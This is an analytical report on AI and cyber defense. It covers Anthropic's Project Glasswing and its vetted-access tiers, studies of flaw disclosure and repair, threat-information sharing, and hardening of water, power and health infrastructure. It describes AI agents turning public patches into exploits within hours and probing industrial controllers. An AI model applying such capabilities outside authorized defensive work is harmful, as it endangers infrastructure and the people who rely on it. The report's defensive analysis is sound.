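If AI is adopted slowly, as some earlier technologies were, the delay may protect jobs but leave hospitals more exposed to attack. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) observes that broadband, mobile devices and social media took longer to deploy than technologists predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, noting that electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factories first had to reorganize around it. In a later essay, they acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through this slow process. Defenders usually do, since a hospital, for example, has to buy a tool, train its staff and fit the tool into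 its routines, while a criminal needs only a tool that works.

The best reply to all this is that AI speeds up defense as well. It can find flaws, write repairs and improve the screening of dangerous orders, so past delays may overstate future ones. How much that helps depends on which part of the delay it shortens:

delay = design ÷ speed-up + approval + installation

Suppose that of the 12 months the hospitals need to protect themselves, four go to designing and testing the defense, three to approval and funding, and five to installation. If AI makes design and testing ten times as fast, the total falls to 8.4 months, still more than twice a four-month buffer. If AI also halves the time for the other two stages, the total falls to 4.4 months, which would nearly fit, as long as AI progress had not shortened the buffer in the meantime.

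In the historical cases, the delay often came after the design was finished. Seat belts were in cars more than a decade before most Americans wore them, and Microsoft had written its patches before the worms arrived. For AI to help defenders keep up, it would have to speed up approval and installation as well as design, and defenders would need tools as good as the attackers' at about the same time. Software that updates itself could meet those conditions, but an old water plant may still have to wait for an engineer to install a patch, however quickly AI writes it.

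## Giving defenders early access and sharing threat information

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its unreleased model can give defenders access to the model before anyone else. This practice, called defender-first access, lets defenders use the adaptation buffer to repair weaknesses while few people can exploit them.

In cybersecurity, early access begins when a developer's testers discover that a model can break into software. The developer chooses organizations to receive access, and they use the model to search for flaws. They check which findings are real and report any in other people's code to the people who maintain it. The maintainers write a fix, but however quickly the model found the flaw, it remains dangerous until users install the fix. The developer later releases the model, or a similar one, to the public.

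### Project Glasswing

The largest trial of this approach began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone can use and modify such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

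One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from Anthropic, states that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. But Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair flaws.

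On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

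A group that large would be hard to supervise. Suppose each member has a 0.5% chance of letting an attacker get its access. With 50 members, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. With 200 it is 63%, and with hundreds of thousands it is practically certain. The damage would be smaller than from stolen model weights, since Anthropic could close the account once it noticed. Even so, a program meant to keep a capability from attackers has to leave out many of the people who need protection.

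Anthropic got around this by releasing a restricted version. ForkLog reported that in June the company made Claude Fable 5 available to all users and reserved Claude Mythos 5, which has the same foundation but fewer restrictions, for Glasswing members. The selected defenders therefore had less than three months before the public got a related model, though that model's safeguards limited its use for hacking.

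### Vetted access as a permanent arrangement

Early access has since become an ongoing system of permissions. In October 2026, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into an expanded program with three tiers, which differ in how much the safeguards block. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
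|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Organizations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

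Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. A firm that wants to sell penetration tests needs a recognized accreditation or public credit for finding a security flaw. A small firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Such checks should stop a casual criminal, but they would be less effective against a foreign intelligence service that can set up a plausible company.

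OpenAI has similarly limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. It also runs Patch the Planet, which provides models and funding to support experts who help open-source maintainers confirm and fix flaws.

Vetted access has also spread beyond computer security. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar program for life scientists. The head start helps less there, because a biologist who discovers how to make a pathogen more dangerous cannot protect the world's population with anything like a software update.

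### Whether early access made software safer

The best evidence so far comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms that did not. The 13 were the launch partners, including Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May. None of the Chinese firms could join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all of its models since September 2025. Mosk counted the flaws each firm published in its own products from October 2025 to September 2026. The estimate is the change in this count at the firms with access minus the change at the Chinese firms over the same months, which cancels out any influence that affected both groups equally.

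Firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they would have if they had followed the trend among Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. The rise was about 150% for flaws that would let an attacker do the most damage. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, did not change the result. Mosk also ran the test as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups' trends were already diverging.

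The firms' own security teams went from finding about 4 published flaws a month per firm to 32, but these accounted for only about a third of the increase. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also reported about three times as many flaws to these firms as before. Some of them may have been using publicly available models to search famous products. Mosk's comparison removes this effect only if outsiders began searching Chinese products just as eagerly, so the rise in internal discoveries is the clearest sign that access itself mattered.

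Repairs did not slow down. Mosk ruled out a slowdown of more than about 13% using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers and logs the dates of each report and fix. The teams that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before. But the records cover only flaws that firms had fixed and published. The extra disclosures came to about 470 a month across the 13 firms, while Anthropic's partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Many of the remaining flaws may have been waiting for someone with time to repair them.

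The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not fall. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the 13 firms' newly published flaws a month within three months of publication. Publishing more flaws can cut the share by more than half even if it prevents no attacks. At 29 flaws per firm, the firms published 377 a month, and 6.5 is 1.7% of that. With 36 more per firm, the total is 845, and 6.5 is 0.8% of that.

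Mosk calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established". The data rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. Attackers do not seem to have gained many useful flaws from the extra disclosures. If defenders are finding flaws before attackers do, attacks should eventually fall, but attackers had probably developed many of the exploits they used in 2026 before the program began.

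Anthropic also did not choose the firms at random. They are among the world's largest software makers, while even the 27 best-known Chinese firms each published an average of only five flaws a month before the launch. Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can tell foreign organizations. Mosk found no sign that these rules changed around the launch. A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, gave a smaller, less certain increase of about 40%. It covered only April and May, before the biggest rise, so it neither confirms nor refutes the larger estimate.

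The study did not measure whether users installed the fixes. A published fix protects those who install it but also helps attackers find the flaw, so people who never update could be worse off than if nobody had found it.

### Why so few open-source flaws have fixes

Another count from the same month looks much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models find. By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and marked 217 fixed, or 0.6%. Since early September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

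Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, confirmed these numbers against Anthropic's own but disputed VulnCheck's interpretation of them. The ledger covers only open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find and fix a flaw in its own product, the fix does not appear there. Anthropic also counted 629 open-source flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, including some where the maintainers never answered the report.

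Most of the 37,966 findings are suspicions that no person has checked, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers. The 629 fixes are about 12% of those reported, which is still low after seven months, though some of the reports were recent.

Mosk and VulnCheck can both be right because they measured different software at different stages. Mosk counted published flaws in the products of large companies, which have paid staff to repair their own code, while VulnCheck counted everything a model had flagged in open-source code, where a volunteer may have to assess a stranger's report in their spare time. The groups overlap slightly because Mosk's 13 firms include the Linux Foundation, and excluding it makes the estimated rise in disclosures larger. Anthropic saw the same contrast in May. Business customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks,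 mostly in their own code, while only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had patches.

VulnCheck's best-supported criticism concerns the burden on volunteers. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, had judged 25 of Anthropic's reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as minor.

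Anthropic reports a much better rate, with outside security firms confirming 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they checked. That figure counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Curl may also be an unusually hard case, because people have already searched it so thoroughly that few serious flaws are left.

Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search, checks each flaw it finds, and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. He had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. This is his own account, and checking tens of thousands of findings this way would take many more reviewers. Anthropic's $4 million in donations looks small beside $100 million in credits, even if members can also use the credits to write patches.

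### How warnings reach the people who need them

Sharing what one defender learns helps other defenders, but it can also help attackers. Software companies manage this tradeoff through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the software's maintainer and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. The delay gives maintainers time to write a fix and users time to install it.

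Flaws are hard to keep secret in open-source projects such as Firefox because fixes are public before users receive them. Jericho (2026), in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, describes how a researcher noticed a fix to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, in May 2026 and published the flaw before the agreed date. Since AI models can turn such fixes into exploits, keeping a flaw's details secret for 45 days after a patch may expose users more than it protects them.

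AI has also multiplied duplicate reports. A maintainer can receive five different descriptions of the same flaw from five people in one week, according to the website of Akrites, a joint effort to deal with the problem (quoted in Wheeler, 2026). The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several banks and security companies. It gives maintainers a shared response team and a single process for receiving reports, and it will repair important packages that nobody maintains anymore.

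One of its members, the software company Chainguard, has collected more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches. In The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), the company says the bottleneck was always disclosing fixes responsibly, not writing them. Many of its findings concern only old versions of programs. The maintainers fixed the current version years ago without issuing a warning, so people still running an old version have no reason to think they are in danger.

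The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced in July under an executive order signed on June 2. The Treasury runs it with the Pentagon and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It collects software flaws that AI has found, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by urgency. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, it then reports them to software makers through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

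Companies take part voluntarily, so the clearinghouse needs their trust, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. When the clearinghouse launched, the government had not explained who could join, how it would protect companies' submissions or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Companies might worry that the Pentagon, which attacks foreign networks as well as defending American ones, would want to keep some flaws secret so that it could exploit them. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for hackers.

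Defenders also need to know what attackers are doing. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center for this purpose. A bank under attack sends the center the internet addresses and malicious files involved, and the center warns other banks, usually without naming the victim. This works well when criminals reuse the same files and addresses. If AI lets them produce new ones for every target, descriptions of their methods will probably be more useful than lists of files and addresses.

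AI developers can add information that no bank has. When they close an account for misuse, they can see what the user asked for and how the model helped, and some publish reports on such cases. A whole industry can learn about a new method early from these reports. But a developer sees only what happens on its own servers, so the reports will be less informative about actual attacks as criminals move to open-weight models on their own machines.

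Companies are more willing to share threat information if they can't be sued for it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability for sharing this information and from antitrust claims when competitors cooperate on security. It also keeps the information confidential and limits regulators' use of it against the company that provided it. The law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether everything they do through Gold Eagle qualifies for this protection.

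The cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a stopgap now keeps it in force until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Associations of infrastructure operators call renewal urgent because of AI (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long-term renewal only with an added provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A company lawyer can reasonably advise against joining a sharing scheme whose legal protection may disappear within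 days.

### Who is left out

A program that favors organizations whose failure would affect 100 million people leaves out small ones by design. A rural water company can now apply for Defense Access, but it needs a paid plan and has to replace its access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will also need a phishing-resistant login method. Even with access, it could do little about flaws in purchased software it cannot change. Small operators may therefore gain more when their suppliers get the model. Anthropic included many software suppliers in its June expansion, but a small company's supplier may not be among them.

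Poorer countries are in a similar position. The launch partners were all American, and a membership spanning "more than 15 countries" still leaves most countries without a member. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. A clinic in a country with no members still benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but there may be nobody searching for flaws in the national health ministry's own software. In *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, publicized how local organizations can apply. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle, since the price of a Mythos model has fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

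Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, although many earn money from rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and estimated that, after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. If the model drove researchers to less-searched software, some of its benefit reached companies without access. The evidence for this shift is weaker than the evidence for the rise in disclosures, because researchers' reports on the Glasswing firms may already have been declining before the launch. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access, but not for the tiers that allow them to write exploits, which researchers often need to prove that a flaw is serious.

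### The power to choose

Whoever chooses which defenders get early access influences which companies can sell secure products and which countries have safe software. Anthropic did not publish the names of the 150 organizations it added in June, so outsiders cannot check whether they meet its criterion for access. A security company without access has to compete with Cisco or Palo Alto Networks, which had it from the start. Anthropic also sells security tools built on its models, and organizations that rebuild their defenses around early access are likely to become paying customers.

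Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic decides that application too. The company needs some freedom to act quickly, since a criminal with an account could do great damage within hours. It could still publish its reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the company after closing the account.

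Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control set by a private firm, because it allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines. The US government has also imposed export controls itself, through a directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After lifting the controls on Mythos 5, it approved renewed access for a set of American organizations. A foreign hospital that relied on the model would have lost access through no fault of its own.

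At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this work. That would reduce the company's conflict of interest, but an American body would still favor American priorities, and an international one might have to decide whether to admit Chinese firms. Competition between developers also offers some protection, because an organization that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI, but both companies are subject to the same US export controls. Defenders that neither company will serve may have to wait until an open-weight model of similar ability is released, and criminals can download it the same day.

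## Hardening critical infrastructure and essential services

A rural water company without early access to the best AI models still has to withstand attackers who use AI. Most of the defenses available to it predate advanced AI, and it can adopt many of them without using AI itself.

### What AI changes for an operator

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers have run software meant for authorized break-in tests on cheap open-weight models. The software lets AI agents search a network and try one weakness after another. None of the weaknesses was new, but the agents search exhaustively, learn from each failure and cost little. In minutes, they can find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.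 The NCSC believes that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar move from asking chatbots for help to running teams of AI agents. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that intruders still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but agents now carry out whole stages of a break-in. One operation turned newly released patches into attacks without human help. The FBI warned in November that attackers had used the most prominent of these tools, Artex, against energy and healthcare organizations, among others.

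Both accounts are based on detected attacks and would omit stealthier ones, so the NCSC's estimate of how much is preventable may be too high.

Power stations and waterworks used to be partly protected because few hackers had learned to attack programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run their pumps and breakers. Security experts say in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that AI is sharply lowering this barrier. In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to probe Siemens controllers in the United States (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The NCSC expects attackers to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology "at scale" by 2028, Computer Weekly reports.

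Hostile states could already carry out many cyberattacks on infrastructure without advanced AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believes states were behind about 75% of them, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. AI probably makes more difference to criminals and small groups, who previously lacked the skill for such attacks.

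### The patching race

Once a security fix is public, attackers can use it to build an attack before people install the patch. In Epoch AI's Firefox tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for about $1,000 each. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that each attack took at most 48 hours to build, and the fastest took 12. Firefox updates weekly, so if a fix is already public when one version comes out but reaches users only with the next, attackers this fast would have a working exploit at least five days before users get the fix.

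The $1,000 is the cost of an additional attack after the first. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total on Firefox and a similar sum on Google's Chrome, where they did not succeed. But no company that hosted the model refused their requests. The researchers advise developers to release fixes faster and keep them private until release.

Faster attacks affect a browser and a power plant differently. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days after a patch's release to exploit the flaw it fixes, and now need two. A browser that updates weekly used to get the patch before attackers were ready, but now it may not. If patches are released evenly through the year, a plant that installs them only at its annual shutdown was already exposed for an average of about 163 days per flaw, and is now exposed for about 180. The lower price of an attack probably matters more to the plant than the extra two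 and a half weeks, because many more people can afford to attack while it is exposed.

An attacker with AI agents can reach many victims using few resources. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm a16z, describes how one person used AI agents to exploit two flaws in a print-management program four days after the flaws became public. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

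Attackers may not need a patch to find the flaw it fixes. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, and who could have exploited it well before the public fix. Operators therefore need defenses that still work when attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched.

### Reducing what attackers can reach

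An operator first has to find out what equipment it owns and which parts can be reached from the internet. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a digest by the NCSC's chief technology officer, advises organizations to know, manage and minimize this exposure. The work is cheap because it takes mostly staff time, but cutting a connection has a continuing cost, since somebody may have to drive to a remote pump that a contractor used to adjust online.

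Old industrial sites often lack a complete list of their equipment because contractors have been adding to it for decades. On an office network, technicians can build such a list with software that queries every device, but those queries can crash an old industrial controller. Staff at a waterworks may instead have to monitor network traffic passively or walk around the site and write down what they find.

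The operator can then patch what it has found. The NCSC recommends automatic updates where possible and ranking other updates by risk, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. An office laptop needs only a restart, but a treatment plant may have to test the patch on spare equipment, get the supplier's approval and stop part of the process to install it.

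Many controllers stay in service for 20 years or more, long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches. The NCSC wants organizations to replace such technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it. An operator that cannot yet afford this can put the controller behind a filter that passes only the few commands the process needs. The filter costs far less than a new controller, but engineers have to keep its rules up to date, and anyone who gets past it can still exploit the controller's unpatched flaws.

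Segmentation puts control systems on a separate network from the office, so an attacker can't open a valve with a stolen office password. All traffic between the two networks goes through a few guarded points. Where the office only needs to read data, a one-way gateway can make it physically impossible to send commands back. The operator has to pay for equipment, new cabling and planned shutdowns, and the separation makes engineers' work somewhat less convenient, which tempts them to create shortcuts around it.

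Old controllers need network separation most, because many execute any command they receive without checking who sent it. They can also be the hardest to separate, since they often share one network with everything else in a plant that cannot shut down for rewiring.

Segmentation is also weaker when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose an intruder is in the office network and the barrier stops 95% of attempts to cross it. A single try has a 5% chance of success, but an AI agent can make 20 tries at almost no cost, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

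### Detecting intruders

Detection limits the number of tries an intruder gets, so even a mediocre alarm can add a lot of protection to a decent barrier. If each attempt has a 5% chance of crossing the barrier, and each failed attempt has a 30% chance of alerting staff who then shut the intruder out, the intruder's overall chance of crossing is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 15%.

The NCSC finds that the new attack tools are currently noisy and easy to detect, and Google's analysts write that the tools "trade stealth for velocity". Both warn that later tools may be harder to detect.

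Watching one screen around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees, which is more than many small utilities can staff. Old controllers are harder to monitor because they keep few records and cannot run security software, so the operator has to look for odd commands in the network traffic. Staff may also be too slow to stop an attack, since the print-server campaign compromised 11 organizations within 26 seconds of its launch.

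Software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines can react in time, but a false alarm could interrupt a town's water supply. According to Martin, David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### Running by hand

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Repairing the control systems took much longer, because the attackers had also wiped computers and disabled the devices that relayed commands. More than two months later, the distributors were still running parts of their networks manually.

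Few operators could do this for so long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, only 15% of respondents thought their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, 2026). Others might manage a reduced service, and an exercise would be a stronger test than a survey. The figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that wants to make operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security.

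Labor is the main cost. If a water company has 30 pumping stations and each needs one person day and night, it has to staff 5,040 hours a week. That takes 126 people working 40 hours each, or 70 people on 72-hour emergency weeks. A company that has automated its stations may have only a dozen operators.

Old equipment is an advantage when a system has to be run by hand, because it often still has the hand wheels and switches that later designs left out, but the people who knew how to use them have retired. Regular practice preserves the skill, though it requires overtime and carries some risk that a trainee makes a mistake on a live system. Hospitals also have to practice with paper charts, and shops that want to keep trading when card payments fail need to be able to take cash.

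In its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on keeping life-safety functions running, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. For example, a hospital with its own water tank can wait for repairs whether an AI agent or a burst main cut off its supply.

### Restoring service

Ireland's public health service needed about four months to recover from a ransomware attack in 2021. Criminals encrypted its systems on May 14 and handed over the key for free six days later, but the servers were not all working again until September 21. Even with the key, technicians had to decrypt, clean and check the machines before staff could trust them.

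Restoring service quickly requires spare machines, rehearsals, and backups that attackers cannot reach. With old industrial equipment, the only copy of the program that runs a pump may be in the controller or on an engineer's aging laptop. Copying those programs to offline storage is cheap, so it is probably one of the best early investments. Compatible spare controllers can be much harder to find, because the manufacturer may no longer sell them.

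The length of an outage depends on how long an operator can run by hand and how quickly it can restore its systems. An operator that can run by hand for two days but needs ten to restore its systems goes without normal service for eight. Doubling its manual endurance would save two of those days, while halving the restoration time would save five. The better investment depends on what each costs, but an operator that plans only for the first 48 hours could easily overlook the eight days that follow.

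### When backups fail together

Operators often protect a vital function by duplicating it. If each of two backup systems fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). But the failures are seldom fully independent. For example, two generators may share a fuel tank, and two data centers may use the same login service. Engineers call a single failure that disables both systems a common-cause failure.

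Let p be the chance that one backup fails and b the share of failures with a common cause. Then, to a close approximation:

chance that both fail = b × p + ((1 − b) × p)²

With p at 1% and b at a tenth, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%. The total is about 0.11%, nearly all of it from the shared cause, and is 11 times the figure for independent backups. Adding a third backup with the same shared weakness lowers the risk only to 0.10%, while halving the share of common-cause failures lowers it to 0.06% with no extra backup. A different kind of backup therefore usually reduces risk more than another copy.

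These percentages describe accidents, but an attacker deliberately looks for the shared weakness, so b could be close to 1 during an attack. On one night in October 2026, attackers sabotaged refrigeration controllers in more than 700 French stores, causing fires and food losses in the tens of millions of euros. France attributed the campaign to Iran, as Whitehouse recounts. A supermarket chain that planned to serve a broken store's customers from the next store would have found many of its stores broken at once.

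Automatic updates help defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but a faulty update can disable many systems at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed one that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines and hospitals. Backup computers with the same software crashed as well. A supplier can reduce this danger by updating a small share of machines first and waiting a few hours to see whether problems appear. This also gives attackers more time, but a short delay seems worthwhile when a bad update could stop every hospital that uses the product.

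### Dependence on a few AI and cloud suppliers

AI is adding new ways for many systems to fail at once. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against its failures. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle with. This time the investment is concentrated in a handful of companies. An AI failure at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while one at a utility could cut off power or water.

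AI in turn depends on infrastructure, because its data centers need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator might rely on a cloud-based AI system to plan its recovery from a blackout. If the data center's generators ran out of fuel before the grid was restored, the operator would lose the system while still needing it. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. That displacement would remove the staff needed to run systems manually.

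Failures at a single supplier already affect many customers at once. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a worldwide outage of Microsoft 365 within a few weeks of November 2026, and a breach at the AI supplier Fireworks that also hit Cursor, Notion and Uber. A hospital could be exposed in the same way. If it buys scheduling, translation and security software from three vendors, it may not know that all three use the same AI company.

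Buying from two AI companies helps only if they do not share a cloud provider, and a US government order could still stop both, as the suspension of Anthropic's models earlier in 2026 showed. A small open-weight model on the operator's own computers would avoid both risks, but it would be less capable, and the operator would have to secure and maintain it. Operators would not have this option if a few companies controlled all capable models.

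Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests to check that the failure of one part of the AI infrastructure does not bring down the rest. A utility could run a small version by disconnecting its AI supplier for a day and seeing what stops working. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The designation would bring federal security help but could lead to disputes with the agencies that already handle AI policy.

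Pendleton and colleagues argue that operators should add safeguards now, while investment in AI is high and before changes become too expensive. The history of industrial controllers supports their argument. Decades ago, engineers left out a password check, and their successors are still paying to contain the resulting weakness.

### What the law requires

The table gives the main duties for power, water, health and payments.

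| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties | First report of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| US electricity reliability standards | Large power plants and transmission operators | Equipment lists, guarded network boundaries, patch reviews, recovery plans | 1 hour |
| America's Water Infrastructure Act (2018) | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people | Risk assessment and emergency plan, with a review every five years | None |
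| US health data security rule (HIPAA) | Hospitals and other holders of health records | Backups, disaster recovery, a plan for operating in an emergency | Up to 60 days, for breaches of patient data |
| US bank incident rule | Banks | Notifying the regulator | 36 hours |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organizations in energy, water, health and other sectors | Risk management, backups, supplier security | 24 hours |
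| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, payment firms and other financial companies | Testing, recovery plans, control of technology suppliers | 4 hours after classifying it as major |
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations (2018) | Operators of essential services in energy, water, health and other sectors | "Appropriate and proportionate" security | 72 hours |

American cybersecurity law is strictest for electricity, but it still allows slow patching. Operators of the more important grid systems have 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk. An attacker who needs only two days to exploit the flaw could strike weeks before the patch is installed. The rules for water systems are weaker. The Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems, but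 withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations sued. A 2022 law would require operators across critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA's rule takes effect. In 2025, CISA postponed that rule to May 2026.

The EU goes further on suppliers. NIS2 allows the most important organizations to be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although many member states were late in writing it into national law. Under the financial law, European regulators can directly supervise technology companies that much of the financial sector depends on, including large cloud providers. The Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to provide security updates from December 2027. Products sold before then are exempt unless the maker substantially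 changes them, so the requirement won't cover the old controllers that most need updates.

Britain is revising its 2018 rules through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was at report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. As introduced, the bill would extend the rules to data centers and to companies that manage other organizations' computer systems, and would require a first incident report within 24 hours.

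Most of these laws require an operator to have a plan but do not set how soon service must return. British financial regulation comes closer by requiring banks to decide how long each important service could be down before it caused intolerable harm. Since March 2025, banks have also had to be able to stay within that limit in severe but plausible disruptions. Under the same duty, a water company whose crews could run its pumps by hand for only 48 hours would have to show that it could restore its control systems within that time.

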